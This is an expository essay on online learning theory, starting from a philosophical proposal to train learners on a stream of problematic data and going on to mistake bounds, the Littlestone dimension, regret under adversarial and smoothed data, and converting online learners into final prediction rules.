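# Online learning and the search for disconfirming evidence in machine learning

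## The proposal to train on a stream of problematic data

Supervised learning is the part of machine learning in which an algorithm, the learner, works out a function from examples that come with correct answers. For an email filter, each example pairs an input (the text of a message) with a label ("spam" or "not spam"), and the learner has to produce a function, called a prediction rule, that labels new messages. Most supervised learners choose their rule using a fixed collection of examples, the training set, and learn nothing more afterward.

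*A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*, by the philosophers Buchholz and Raidl (2022), suggests instead training on a constant supply of new examples chosen to be difficult for the learner. The suggestion takes up two sentences and a footnote in a paper mostly about something else, and it needs some clarification before anyone can test it.

### Training on a fixed sample

A prediction rule is a function $h: X \to Y$ from the set $X$ of possible inputs to the set $Y$ of labels. The learner chooses its rule from a hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$, a restricted set of such functions that its designer fixes in advance. If each input is a list of $d$ numbers, $\mathcal{H}$ might contain the linear rules, which multiply each number by a coefficient and add up the results, with one rule for every choice of coefficients. For a neural network, the designer fixes an architecture,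 which consists of the pattern of connections among many simple units and the function that each unit applies to what it receives. Each setting of the connection strengths, or weights, then gives one rule in the class.

A loss function $\ell$ scores a single prediction against the true label. The simplest one charges 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The standard method of training picks the rule with the lowest average loss on the $n$ training examples:

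$$\text{average loss of } h = \frac{\ell(h(x_1), y_1) + \dots + \ell(h(x_n), y_n)}{n},$$

where $x_1$ is the input of the first example, $y_1$ is its true label, and so on.

Low average loss on old examples is only useful if it carries over to new ones. The usual justification assumes i.i.d. data, which means that every example, past or future, is drawn independently from the same probability distribution $P$. Suppose a finite class $\mathcal{H}$ contains a rule that is always right. A bad rule, one that errs on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the inputs that $P$ produces, gets a single random example right with probability at most $1-\varepsilon$. Because the examples are independent, it gets all $n$ right with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is no more than $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Summing over the class, the probability that any bad rule gets all $n$ right is at most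 $|\mathcal{H}|e^{-\varepsilon n}$. With 1,000 rules in the class, 231 examples are enough to be 99% sure that every rule that gets them all right errs on at most 5% of inputs.

The multiplication step requires independence, and the 5% applies only to inputs from $P$. If someone picks examples because the current rule fails on them, the calculation no longer applies and a different argument is needed.

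A learner can also reach zero average loss with a useless rule. For example, a spam filter could store every training message with its label and answer "not spam" to everything else. It would be perfect on the training set but let through every new piece of spam. This is an extreme case of overfitting, in which a rule matches the peculiarities of the sample at the expense of whatever would help with new inputs. The classical remedy is a smaller or simpler hypothesis class. Buchholz and Raidl stress that large neural networks fit this picture badly. The hypothesis classes of these networks are rich enough to match almost any data, and the networks match the training set almost perfectly, yet they still predict well on new inputs.

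Networks have far too many weight settings for a learner to compare them one by one, so training improves a single setting in small steps. Stochastic gradient descent starts from random weights $w_0$. At step $t$ it picks a training example (or a small batch) at random and computes the gradient of the loss on it, which is the direction in which a change of weights raises that loss fastest. Then it moves a little the opposite way:

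$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla \ell_t(w_t),$$

where $\ell_t(w)$ is the loss on that example under weights $w$, and $\eta$ is a small step size. The learner usually goes through the same training set many times. The final prediction rule is the one that it keeps when training ends.

### Falsification, and where training departs from it

In Karl Popper's account of falsification, scientists cannot verify universal hypotheses and should try to refute them instead. No number of black ravens can prove that all ravens are black, but a single white raven refutes the claim. Scientists should then replace the refuted hypothesis with the simplest one that fits the evidence. In practice, one odd observation is not enough to reject a serious theory, because instruments malfunction and people make mistakes. Popper asked for a reproducible effect, but did not specify what counts as one.

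Buchholz and Raidl read a prediction rule $h$ as a set of universal claims, one for each input $x$, that anything with features $x$ has the label $h(x)$. The white raven then corresponds to a counterexample, a labelled input that the current rule gets wrong. They draw four parallels between training a network and the philosopher Imre Lakatos's refined version of Popper's account. The proposal comes from two places where the comparison fails.

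Buchholz and Raidl see two differences between science and network training. Science usually advances through new observations, while a network is trained on the same data set at every step. Popper's scientists also design experiments to test a hypothesis as severely as they can, whereas network training is an automatic, rule-based procedure. Buchholz and Raidl therefore think it "might be beneficial" to give learning algorithms a constant stream of new data, in a process "actively aiming at confronting the algorithm with new problematic data". They hope this would make the final prediction rule more robust. A footnote names online learning as a field that is trying to make progress in this direction. In online learning, a learner predicts, sees the true answer and updates, one example at a time.

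That is all of it. They offer no algorithm, theorem or experiment for the idea, and they define neither "problematic" nor "robustness".

Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009), in *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory*, observed that learning theory usually deals with passively recorded data, while Popperian scientists look for the weak points of their theories. Their example is the claim that a flat plane can separate women from men in a three-dimensional space of weight, height and waist size. Suppose a researcher has found a woman at 60 kg, 160 cm and 80 cm, and a man at 70 kg, 170 cm and 90 cm. A Popperian would then look for a woman at 80 kg, 180 cm and 100 cm. The man would lie on a straight line between the two women, so no plane could put both women on one side and him on the other.

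The same three people would matter little to a statistician who only wanted a linear rule that is right 90% of the time. A counterexample refutes a universal claim but may barely affect a claim about averages. In a training set of a million examples, one error adds a millionth to the average loss.

The second departure, the contrast between an automatic procedure and an active endeavour, is also less sharp than it looks. A program can search for failures by following rules, without creativity. Ordinary training doesn't include this search, but there seems to be no reason in principle why a machine couldn't conduct it.

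The proposal also runs together three matters that can vary independently: when the data arrive, who chooses them, and how anyone judges success.

### When the data arrive

In batch learning, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) describe it in *Online Learning*, the learner receives its training examples, settles on a rule, and only then starts to predict. Online learning interleaves these steps. *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2012), the survey that Buchholz and Raidl cite, uses rain as an example. Each day the learner receives meteorological measurements and predicts whether it will rain tomorrow. The next day it receives the true answer and suffers a loss if its prediction was wrong. The stream is the sequence of examples the learner receives in this way.

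The proposal requires at least some of the data to arrive after the learner has a rule, because an input is only problematic relative to a rule that gets it wrong. Batches of a thousand examples would work just as well as single examples, provided each batch is collected against the latest version of the rule.

Presenting data sequentially achieves fairly little by itself. Stochastic gradient descent already processes examples singly or in small batches, and a stream of fresh i.i.d. examples amounts to a bigger training set. The stream also becomes less instructive as the learner improves. For a rule that errs on 1% of inputs, 10,000 draws will contain about 100 counterexamples. At an error rate of 0.1%, finding 100 counterexamples takes about 100,000 draws. A passive stream therefore supplies the fewest counterexamples for the best rules, which is probably the strongest practical reason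 to search for them actively.

### Who chooses the data

For the email filter there are at least four candidates:

- Nature, in the sense that messages arrive as people happen to send them. The i.i.d. assumption is an idealisation of this case.
- An opponent, such as a spammer who studies the filter and rewords messages until they get through.
- The learner, which could pick from a pile of unsorted mail the messages whose labels it asks a person to supply. This is active learning.
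- A hired critic, whose job is to write messages that the current filter gets wrong and to hand them over with their correct labels.

The spammer and the critic might write the same message, but the critic reports the failure at once, while the spammer has every reason to keep quiet about it.

Online learning theory allows for adversarial data. Shalev-Shwartz makes no statistical assumption about where the examples come from and lets the sequence adapt to the learner's behaviour, as spam does. But no step of the protocol looks for errors. The learner takes whatever question comes next, and the adversary is a worst case that a mathematical guarantee has to cover. Such a guarantee would cover a stream of problematic data, but someone would still have to produce the stream. The field that Buchholz and Raidl point to in their footnote therefore matches their proposal on when learning happens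 but doesn't include the search for problematic data.

The proposal needs either the learner or a critic to search for problematic data, but Buchholz and Raidl do not say which. Popper's scientists test their own hypotheses, which suggests the learner, while the phrase about confronting the algorithm suggests someone outside it. The choice matters because a learner can only request labels for inputs it can find or construct, and an outside critic may think of inputs the learner would never have considered.

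The labels have to be reliable, whoever searches for the problematic data. As Shalev-Shwartz points out, an opponent who may fix the "true" answer after hearing the prediction can declare every prediction wrong, and no learner can prevent this. Ordinary labelling mistakes also cause difficulty. According to Buchholz and Raidl, averaging over many examples protects a learner from a few erroneous ones, but a learner that trains mainly on its apparent failures loses much of this protection. If a mail filter is wrong on 1% of messages and the people who label them independently mislabel 1%, about half of the disagreements between filter and label are labelling errors. Having someone recheck the label before the learner trains on it would be a fairly natural counterpart to Popper's demand for a reproducible effect.

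### How success is judged

Online learning measures performance during the run. In Shalev-Shwartz's account, the learner aims for a low total loss over the whole stream, and the theory bounds either the number of errors or the gap between the learner's loss and that of the best fixed rule. This is the right measure for a spam filter that learns while in use, because each error along the way loses a wanted message or lets an unwanted one through.

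Total loss is the wrong score for the proposal, because someone who feeds a learner only counterexamples raises that loss on purpose. A Popperian scientist similarly counts a refutation as progress. Buchholz and Raidl care about the errors that the final prediction rule makes after training ends.

The proposal doesn't define robustness, so it is unclear which inputs the model should improve on. Suppose 1% of mail is spam in some disguise, and a filter misses all of it while misclassifying 2% of the remaining mail. Training on the disguised messages fixes that failure completely but raises the error on the remaining mail to 3%.

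| Share of disguised spam in the test mail | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (today's mail) | 2.98% | 2.97% |
| 20% (spammers catch on) | 21.6% | 2.4% |
| 100% (a critic's test set) | 100% | 0% |

On today's mail, the extra training barely reduces the error. If spammers notice the gap and the disguise spreads, the retrained filter's error would be a ninth of the original's. A critic who tests only with disguised messages would report a perfect repair. All three results compare the same two filters, so the claim that training on failures makes a rule "more robust" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the test inputs.

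The proposal needs more than the result in the top row, because a rule that only matches its predecessor on ordinary data is no more robust. How much more it needs is an open question. The hypothetical filter has learned to recognize one disguise, but the table doesn't show how it would handle a disguise that no critic has thought of yet.

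## Online learning when an opponent may choose the data

Online learning theory gets its worst-case guarantees by treating prediction as a game between the learner and an opponent who supplies the data.

### The game and the halving algorithm

Both players know the hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$, and labels are 0 or 1. Round $t$ has four steps:

1. The opponent picks an input $x_t$ and shows it to the learner.
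2. The learner predicts a label $\hat{y}_t$.
3. The opponent reveals the true label $y_t$.
4. The learner suffers a loss of 1 if the prediction was wrong, and updates.

Every example is first a test example and then a training example, as Krishnamurthy (2017) points out in *Lecture 14*.

The theory has to restrict the labels, or the opponent could call every prediction wrong. The simplest restriction is to make the stream realizable, meaning that some rule in $\mathcal{H}$ is right about every example. Even then, as Li, Wang and Ye (2025) explain in *Private Online Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, the opponent need not choose the true rule in advance, as long as some rule in $\mathcal{H}$ fits all the labels when the game ends.

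Suppose $\mathcal{H}$ contains $N$ rules, and call the rules that fit every example so far the survivors. A learner that simply follows one survivor until it fails may need $N-1$ mistakes to find the true rule, because each mistake might eliminate only the rule it was following. The halving algorithm lets all the survivors vote and predicts the majority label. Whenever it errs, at least half of the survivors voted for the wrong label and drop out. After $M$ mistakes at most $N/2^M$ rules survive. The true rule never drops out, so $N/2^M \ge 1$, which gives

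$$M \le \log_2 N.$$

An email filter might give each message a whole-number score and mark it as spam if the score reaches some cutoff between 1 and 1,024. If a learner always follows the lowest cutoff consistent with past messages, an opponent can cause 1,023 mistakes by sending harmless messages with scores 1, 2, 3 and so on, because each message rules out only one cutoff. The halving algorithm, which follows the majority vote of the remaining cutoffs, makes at most 10 mistakes.

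No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 10 mistakes when there are 1,024 possible cutoffs. The opponent starts with a message that scores 512, which half of the cutoffs mark as spam and half do not. Whatever the learner predicts, the opponent declares the opposite, and 512 cutoffs remain consistent with that label. The opponent then does the same with a score in the middle of the remaining range, which leaves 256 cutoffs, then 128, and after ten mistakes only one. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, give the general formula: for $c$ ordered cutoffs, the best guarantee is $\log_2 c$ mistakes, rounded down.

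The proof for halving counts only the rounds in which the learner errs. A learner could therefore ignore every example that it gets right and keep the same guarantee, so counterexamples are all it needs. (The same count applies to equivalence queries, in which the learner submits a whole rule and receives a counterexample.)

The guarantee does not limit when the mistakes happen. Krishnamurthy notes that an opponent may send easy examples for half the stream and hard ones afterward. In the spam example, the opponent could send a million spam messages that all score 1,000. The learner would make at most one mistake and still not know whether the cutoff was 3 or 900.

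### The perceptron

Halving is useless for linear rules, because there are infinitely many of them and $\log_2 N$ is infinite. The perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958, handles them by keeping a single weight vector $w$, which starts at zero. With labels written as $-1$ and $+1$, it predicts the sign of $w_t \cdot x_t$ and then updates:

$$w_{t+1} = \begin{cases} w_t + y_t x_t & \text{if the prediction was wrong,} \\ w_t & \text{if it was right.} \end{cases}$$

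*Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2013) surveys the guarantees for the perceptron, starting with a theorem that Novikoff proved in 1962. By this theorem, the perceptron makes at most $(R/\gamma)^2$ mistakes if no input is longer than $R$ and some vector $v$ of length 1 satisfies $y_t(v \cdot x_t) \ge \gamma$ on every example. The second condition means that a plane separates the two labels and every input lies at least a distance $\gamma$ from it.

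The proof compares $v \cdot w$ with the length of $w$. Each mistake adds $y_t x_t$ to $w$, which raises $v \cdot w$ by at least $\gamma$, so after $M$ mistakes $v \cdot w \ge M\gamma$. Each mistake also changes the squared length of $w$ by $2y_t(w_t \cdot x_t) + \|x_t\|^2$. The first term is zero or negative because the prediction was wrong, so the squared length grows by at most $R^2$ per mistake, and the length of $w$ is at most $R\sqrt{M}$. Since $v$ has length 1, $v \cdot w$ cannot exceed the length of $w$. Therefore $M\gamma \le R\sqrt{M}$, and the theorem follows.

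With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes, regardless of the number of input coordinates or the length of the stream. If no plane separates the labels, Mohri and Rostamizadeh show that the number of mistakes is at most $(R/\gamma + \sqrt{L})^2$. Here $L$ is the total amount, in units of $\gamma$, by which a comparison vector $u$ of length at most 1 falls short of the margin $\gamma$ in the rounds where the perceptron erred. In those rounds, an input on the dividing plane of $u$ adds 1 to $L$, and one on the wrong side adds more. If $L$ is 25 in the example, the limit rises from 100 to 225.

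The perceptron is perhaps the classical algorithm closest to what Buchholz and Raidl had in mind. Its final weight vector is a signed sum of counterexamples, and removing all the other examples from the stream would not change it. But the perceptron only uses the counterexamples that arrive and does not search for more. It also learns nothing from an input that falls barely on the correct side of its dividing plane, so its final rule can misclassify such an input after a tiny change.

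### The Littlestone dimension

The size of a class and the margin $\gamma$ each give an upper limit on mistakes. In 1988 Nick Littlestone found the exact worst-case number of mistakes for any class by representing the opponent's strategy as a tree.

Each branching point of a mistake tree holds an input, with one branch for the label 0 and one for the label 1. In the spam example, the score 512 is at the root, 768 is on the branch for "not spam", and 256 is on the branch for "spam". A class shatters the tree if, for every path from the root to a leaf, some rule in the class gives the inputs on that path the labels of its branches. The Littlestone dimension of the class is the depth of the deepest complete tree that it shatters. It is 10 for the 1,024 cutoffs.

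If the dimension is $d$, the opponent can force any deterministic learner to make $d$ mistakes. It starts at the root of a shattered tree of depth $d$, contradicts each prediction, and moves down the branch that matches its answer. Because the tree is shattered, some rule in the class fits all $d$ answers.

The matching upper bound comes from Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm. Like halving, it splits the surviving hypotheses by the label they give $x_t$, but it predicts the label whose subset has the larger Littlestone dimension. *Agnostic Online Learning* (Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, 2009) gives the central step of the proof, which is that every mistake lowers the dimension of the surviving class by at least 1. Suppose a mistake left the dimension at its old value $k$. The subsets for the true label and the predicted label would then both have dimension $k$, so each would shatter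 a tree of depth $k$. Joining the two trees under a new root that holds $x_t$ would give a shattered tree of depth $k+1$, which contradicts the class having dimension $k$. The dimension starts at $d$ and cannot fall below 0, so the algorithm makes at most $d$ mistakes.

The Littlestone dimension is at most $\log_2 N$ and can be smaller. For example, with five points on a line, there are 16 rules that mark an unbroken run of points, counting the one that marks nothing, so halving guarantees at most 4 mistakes. Daga and Ramu's exact formula gives a Littlestone dimension of 3. They also found that the obvious learner, which waits for a marked point and then runs a binary search for each end of the run, is not always optimal. On seven points, an opponent can force it to make 5 mistakes, while the best learner makes at most 4.

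Randomizing its predictions helps the learner a little. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) proved that the lowest expected number of mistakes the learner can guarantee is half the average length of a random path through a shattered tree, for the tree that maximizes this average. This number always lies between $d/2$ and $d$, where $d$ is the Littlestone dimension.

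Computing the optimal strategy is much harder than describing it. Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2025) report in *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls in Online and Transductive Online Learning* that even approximating the Littlestone dimension $d$ to within a constant factor is computationally intractable. They also studied learners that can access the class only through a procedure that takes labelled examples and returns a rule that fits them, which is roughly what ordinary training does. In the worst case, such a learner makes on the order of $2^d$ mistakes instead of $d$, or about a thousand instead of ten when $d$ is 10. Retraining on all the past data after each mistake is therefore a much weaker strategy, in the worst case, than the optimal one.

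### An easy class on which an opponent never runs out of errors

Now let the score $x$ be any real number between 0 and 1. Each cutoff $a$ in that range gives one rule, which labels $x$ as 1 if $x \ge a$ and as 0 otherwise.

This class is about as simple as an infinite class can be. Learning theorists usually measure the richness of a class by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds can give a single point either label, but no threshold labels the lower of two points 1 and the higher one 0, so the VC dimension is 1.

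With i.i.d. data, a learner can choose any cutoff that fits the sample. The cutoff's error exceeds 5% only if the sample contains no examples from the region just below the true cutoff that holds 5% of the probability, or none from the matching region just above it. With $n$ examples, the chance of this is at most $2(0.95)^n$, which is below 1% when $n = 104$.

The Littlestone dimension of the same class is infinite. Sutherland and Hu (2025), in *Online Learning: Realizable Binary Classification*, describe the opponent's strategy, which is the one from the spam example without a last step. The opponent sends $1/2$ and then gives the label the learner did not predict. If that label is 0, the cutoff lies above $1/2$ and the next input is $3/4$; if it is 1, the next input is $1/4$. Each round halves the interval in which the cutoff can lie, and the interval can always be halved again. The learner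 can therefore be wrong in every round, however many there are, while some threshold fits every label.

So a class that needs about a hundred random examples has no mistake bound against an opponent. The opponent needs unlimited precision for this. If scores have only 32 binary digits, binary search caps the mistakes at 32. The learner also gains information from each mistake, which matters more for the proposal to train on problematic data. A learner that always puts its cutoff in the middle of the remaining interval at least halves that interval with every mistake. After 20 mistakes in a row it knows the true cutoff to within a millionth, so on evenly spread scores it would then err less than once in a million messages. Its total loss is as bad as possible, but its current rule is far better than the one a hundred random examples would have produced.

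### When no rule is perfect

Real labels contain noise, and often no rule in the class is always right. In this agnostic setting an opponent can force any number of mistakes, so researchers compare the learner with the best single rule in hindsight. The learner's regret is its total loss on the stream minus that rule's total loss. The aim is for regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, so that the average regret per round shrinks to zero.

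A deterministic learner cannot achieve this even when the class has just two rules, one that always answers 0 and one that always answers 1. The opponent can contradict every prediction, so the learner errs $T$ times. One of the two rules errs at most $T/2$ times, so the regret is at least $T/2$. The learner can avoid this by randomizing its predictions, provided the opponent must fix each label before seeing the random outcome.

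Halving would also break down here, because one mislabelled example can eliminate the best rule. Weighted majority, an algorithm by Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth, lowers the weight of a rule that errs instead of eliminating it. In the randomized version, known as Hedge, all $N$ rules start with weight 1. The learner predicts 1 with a probability equal to the share of the total weight held by rules that predict 1. When the label arrives, the learner multiplies each wrong rule's weight by $e^{-\eta}$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number.

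To see why this works, let $q_t$ be the probability that the learner errs in round $t$, which is also the share of the weight on wrong rules. The total weight shrinks in that round by a factor of $1 - q_t + q_t e^{-\eta}$, which is at most $e^{-\eta q_t + \eta^2/8}$ by a standard inequality due to Hoeffding. If the best rule errs $k$ times, its weight at the end is $e^{-\eta k}$, and the total cannot be smaller than that. Taking logarithms over the whole run gives

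$$(q_1 + \dots + q_T) - k \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The left side is the expected regret. The choice $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$ minimizes the right side, which becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{T}{2} \ln N}.$$

For 10,000 rounds and 100 rules, this bound is about 152. If the best of the 100 rules makes 1,000 errors, the learner's expected number of errors is at most about 1,152, whatever the stream. Here $\eta$ is about 0.06, so each error reduces a rule's weight by about 6%. A learner that doesn't know $T$ in advance can start with a small guess, then double it and restart whenever the stream runs longer than the guess.

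When the class has infinitely many rules, $\ln N$ is infinite, but regret can be bounded using the Littlestone dimension $d$ instead. Ben-David and colleagues showed that the learner can run Hedge over many copies of the Standard Optimal Algorithm, each of which flips its own prediction in a different set of at most $d$ rounds. If any rule in the class had labelled the stream, the Standard Optimal Algorithm would have erred in at most $d$ rounds, so the copy that flips exactly those rounds matches the rule in every round. The number of copies grows roughly like $T^d$, so its logarithm is about $d \ln T$, and the regret is of order $\sqrt{dT \ln T}$. They also proved that no learner can guarantee regret of smaller order than $\sqrt{dT}$.

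Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*, removed the logarithm from the upper bound, so the optimal regret is of order $\sqrt{dT}$. Their proof uses a result about sampling. Suppose someone keeps a random sample of a stream while an opponent watches which items go in and chooses the next items accordingly. If the Littlestone dimension is finite, a sample of fixed size still represents the stream well, however long the stream grows. For some classes of VC dimension 1, no fixed size is enough.

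Filmus and colleagues refined the regret bound to order $\sqrt{kd} + d$, where $k$ is the number of errors the best rule in the class makes. This is a large improvement when that rule is nearly perfect, since $k$ may then be far smaller than $T$.

### Opponents who cannot aim exactly

To force endless errors on a learner of thresholds, an opponent must place each input precisely within a shrinking interval. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2011), in *Online Learning: Stochastic and Constrained Adversaries*, proposed studying what happens when random noise perturbs the inputs the opponent chooses.

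In the version that researchers now use, the opponent picks a probability distribution in each round, and the input is a random draw from it. The distribution must be $\sigma$-smooth, meaning that no set of inputs may receive more than $1/\sigma$ times its probability under some fixed base distribution. With $\sigma = 1$, the opponent has to use the base distribution itself, and the inputs are i.i.d. As $\sigma$ approaches 0, the opponent regains the ability to target single points. If the base distribution is uniform on $[0,1]$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, the opponent has to spread each distribution over at least 1% of the range.

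This is enough to make thresholds learnable. Once the learner has narrowed the cutoff to an interval of length $2^{-20}$, each new input lands in that interval with probability at most $100 \times 2^{-20}$, or about 1 in 10,000. The learner knows the label of any input outside the interval.

Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, proved that the rescue is general, even for an opponent who reacts to everything the learner has done. The optimal regret is of order

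$$\sqrt{T\, d_{VC} \log(1/\sigma)}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $d_{VC}$ is the VC dimension. Their argument shows that the opponent's $T$ inputs almost certainly lie hidden inside a larger i.i.d. sample, of about $T/\sigma$ draws from the base distribution (again up to logarithms). A class that behaves well on i.i.d. data therefore behaves well on the opponent's inputs too. Because $\sigma$ enters through a logarithm, moving from $\sigma = 0.01$ to $\sigma = 0.0001$ raises this regret by a factor of only about 1.4.

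Suppose the current rule errs on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the base distribution, and a critic who hunts for errors always finds a counterexample. All of the critic's draws then fall in a set of probability $\varepsilon$, so the critic can be $\sigma$-smooth only if $\sigma \le \varepsilon$. For a rule that errs on one input in a thousand, $\sigma$ is at most 0.001. As the rule improves, a critic who still always finds a counterexample gets closer to the worst case.

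Haghtalab and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that the learner knows the base distribution. *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption with an algorithm that ordinary training methods could in principle run. In each round, the algorithm attaches fresh random noise to every past example and picks the rule with the lowest total loss on the noisy data. The noise keeps one flipped label from moving the learner to a very different rule. The regret is of order $d_{VC}\sqrt{T/\sigma}$, up to logarithms, and no algorithm without knowledge of the base distribution can improve on the dependence on $\sigma$. At $\sigma = 0.0001$ the factor $\sqrt{1/\sigma}$ is 100, so not knowing the base distribution can add a lot of regret when the critic is good.

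Smoothing is only one way to weaken an opponent. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) describes it as an approximation to independence, because it limits the opponent separately in every round. The opponent can still choose the labels freely.

### Knowing the inputs in advance

In transductive online learning, the opponent must reveal the whole list of unlabelled inputs before the first round, but the labels still arrive one at a time, after each prediction. A spam filter that receives a thousand messages overnight and gets corrections during the day is in roughly this position.

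Thresholds on $[0,1]$ have infinite Littlestone dimension, but they can label 1,000 known scores in only 1,001 ways, so halving makes at most 9 mistakes on those scores. This helps only if the learner sees the list. An opponent who fixed the inputs in advance but kept them hidden could simulate a deterministic learner and choose the same damaging sequence as before.

For 30 years, nobody knew how much the list can help when the Littlestone dimension is a finite number $d$. Earlier work had shown that an opponent can still force at least on the order of $\log d$ mistakes on every class, and that some classes can be learned with $2d/3$ mistakes. *Optimal Mistake Bounds for Transductive Online Learning* (Chase, Hanneke and colleagues, 2025) closed the gap. It proved that an opponent can force at least on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ mistakes on every class of Littlestone dimension $d$, and that for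 every $d$ some class can be learned with order $\sqrt{d}$ mistakes.

The proof of the lower limit uses an opponent who forces a mistake only when each label is supported by at least a fraction of about $2^{-\sqrt{d}}$ of the surviving rules, and otherwise declares the majority label. This keeps the game from ending too early. If one rule out of a million disagreed with the rest, contradicting a learner who predicted the majority label would leave only that rule. The class can start with $2^d$ rules. Each forced mistake divides the number of survivors by at most about $2^{\sqrt{d}}$, and the other rounds remove few, so getting down to one rule takes on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ mistakes.

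The class that attains the limit relies on a way to learn without making mistakes. Chase and colleagues illustrate it with the number 53. In binary, 53 is 110101, and someone guessing the digits one by one against an opponent might get all six wrong. The same number can also be written as a string of 64 digits with a single 1, whose position encodes 53. Someone who always guesses 0 makes at most one mistake and learns just as much. In their class, most labels are similarly easy to guess, and each correct guess still rules out a few candidates. When the list of inputs is available, the learner can gather this information with few mistakes and use it on the inputs where the opponent has real freedom.

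Much of this learning comes from examples that the learner gets right, which the perceptron would ignore. It doesn't work for every class. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains every possible labelling of $d$ inputs, the learner can't infer any label from the others, so the opponent can still force $d$ mistakes. Chase and colleagues also leave open whether any efficient algorithm can limit mistakes to order $\sqrt{d}$ on the classes where that is possible.

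## From a stream to one final prediction rule

Online learning theory gives bounds on the errors a learner makes during a run, but Buchholz and Raidl want a good rule at the end of it. A run of 1,000 rounds can produce 1,000 different rules, one before each round. Choosing among these rules or combining them is called online-to-batch conversion. It works well on an i.i.d. stream, but the standard argument for it fails when the examples are deliberately hard.

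### Each example tests a rule that has not seen it

The risk of a rule is the probability that it errs on a fresh example from the distribution $P$. In round $t$ the learner holds a rule $h_t$ that depends only on the first $t-1$ examples. Example $t$ is therefore fresh, and given everything that happened earlier, the learner errs on it with probability equal to the risk of $h_t$.

Let $m_t$ be 1 if the learner errs in round $t$ and 0 otherwise. The difference between the risk of $h_t$ and $m_t$ then has mean zero given the past, like the winnings from one round of a fair game. The Hoeffding–Azuma inequality limits how lucky a player of such games can be. If each round's winnings lie between $-1$ and $1$, the average over $T$ rounds exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $e^{-T\varepsilon^2/2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives, with probability at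 least $1-\delta$,

$$\frac{\text{risk}(h_1) + \dots + \text{risk}(h_T)}{T} \le \frac{M}{T} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{T}},$$

where $M$ is the number of mistakes. This is the central lemma of Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile, in *On the Generalization Ability of On-line Learning Algorithms*. It holds for any learner, and the size of the hypothesis class does not appear in it. The calculation for a fixed sample had to cover every rule in the class, because the learner chose its rule after seeing all the data. Here each rule faces one example that had no influence on it.

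If a learner makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 rounds and $\delta = 0.05$, the observed error rate is 0.05 and the square root is about 0.077, so with 95% confidence the average risk of the 1,000 rules is at most 12.7%. This bound is looser than necessary because the proof uses only the fact that each difference lies between $-1$ and $1$. Given the past, each difference can take just two values, which are 1 apart, and a version of the inequality that uses this fact halves the second term and lowers the bound to 8.9%. In 2008 Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile sharpened the bound for learners that make few mistakes. If the number of mistakes stays constant as the stream grows, the term they add to the observed error rate shrinks like $\ln T/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt{T}$.

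### Choosing or combining the rules

The lemma is about the average error of the rules, and the last rule can be much worse than that average. Suppose that spam scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true cutoff is 0.49, and the learner always puts its cutoff in the middle of the interval that remains possible. It starts at 0.5 and errs on 1% of messages. Then a spam message with a score of 0.495 arrives. The learner misses it, concludes that the true cutoff is at most 0.495, and moves its own to 0.2475, where it errs on about 24% of messages. A correctly labeled counterexample has made the rule much worse, though later examples would correct this.

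The last rule is a safe choice for the final rule if updates never raise the risk. A lemma in *Bandit Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) covers learners that meet this condition and make at most $M$ mistakes. For $M = 10$, 480 rounds are enough to be 95% sure that the last rule errs on at most 5% of inputs. If it erred on more, every earlier rule would have too, and the run would probably have contained about 24 mistakes or more, which is over the limit of 10.

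Without that property, the learner can draw one of its rules at random for each new input. The expected error is then the average risk, so the 12.7% applies directly. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) gives a version in terms of regret, in which the expected risk of the random draw exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most the regret divided by $T$. In the earlier example of Hedge with 100 rules and 10,000 rounds, this limit is about 1.5 percentage points.

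Another option is to keep the rule that went longest without an error. Suppose the learner changes its rule only after a mistake and makes at most 10 mistakes, so it uses at most 11 rules. A rule with risk above 5% gets 108 fresh examples in a row right with probability at most $e^{-5.4}$, about 0.45%, so the chance that any such rule among the 11 does so is below 5%. Within $11 \times 108 = 1{,}188$ rounds, some rule must get 108 in a row right, and the learner can stop and keep that rule.

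In 1989 Littlestone found a method that needs fewer examples. It tests every rule from the run on a separate validation set. As *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) restates his result, a learner with mistake bound $M$ yields a rule of risk at most $\varepsilon$ from on the order of $(M + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ examples. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues removed the need for the separate set by scoring each rule on the part of the stream that came after it and adding a penalty that grows as that part gets shorter. In a stream of 1,000 rounds, a rule from round 400 is scored on 600 later examples, while one from round 990 is scored on only ten and needs a much lower error rate to be chosen.

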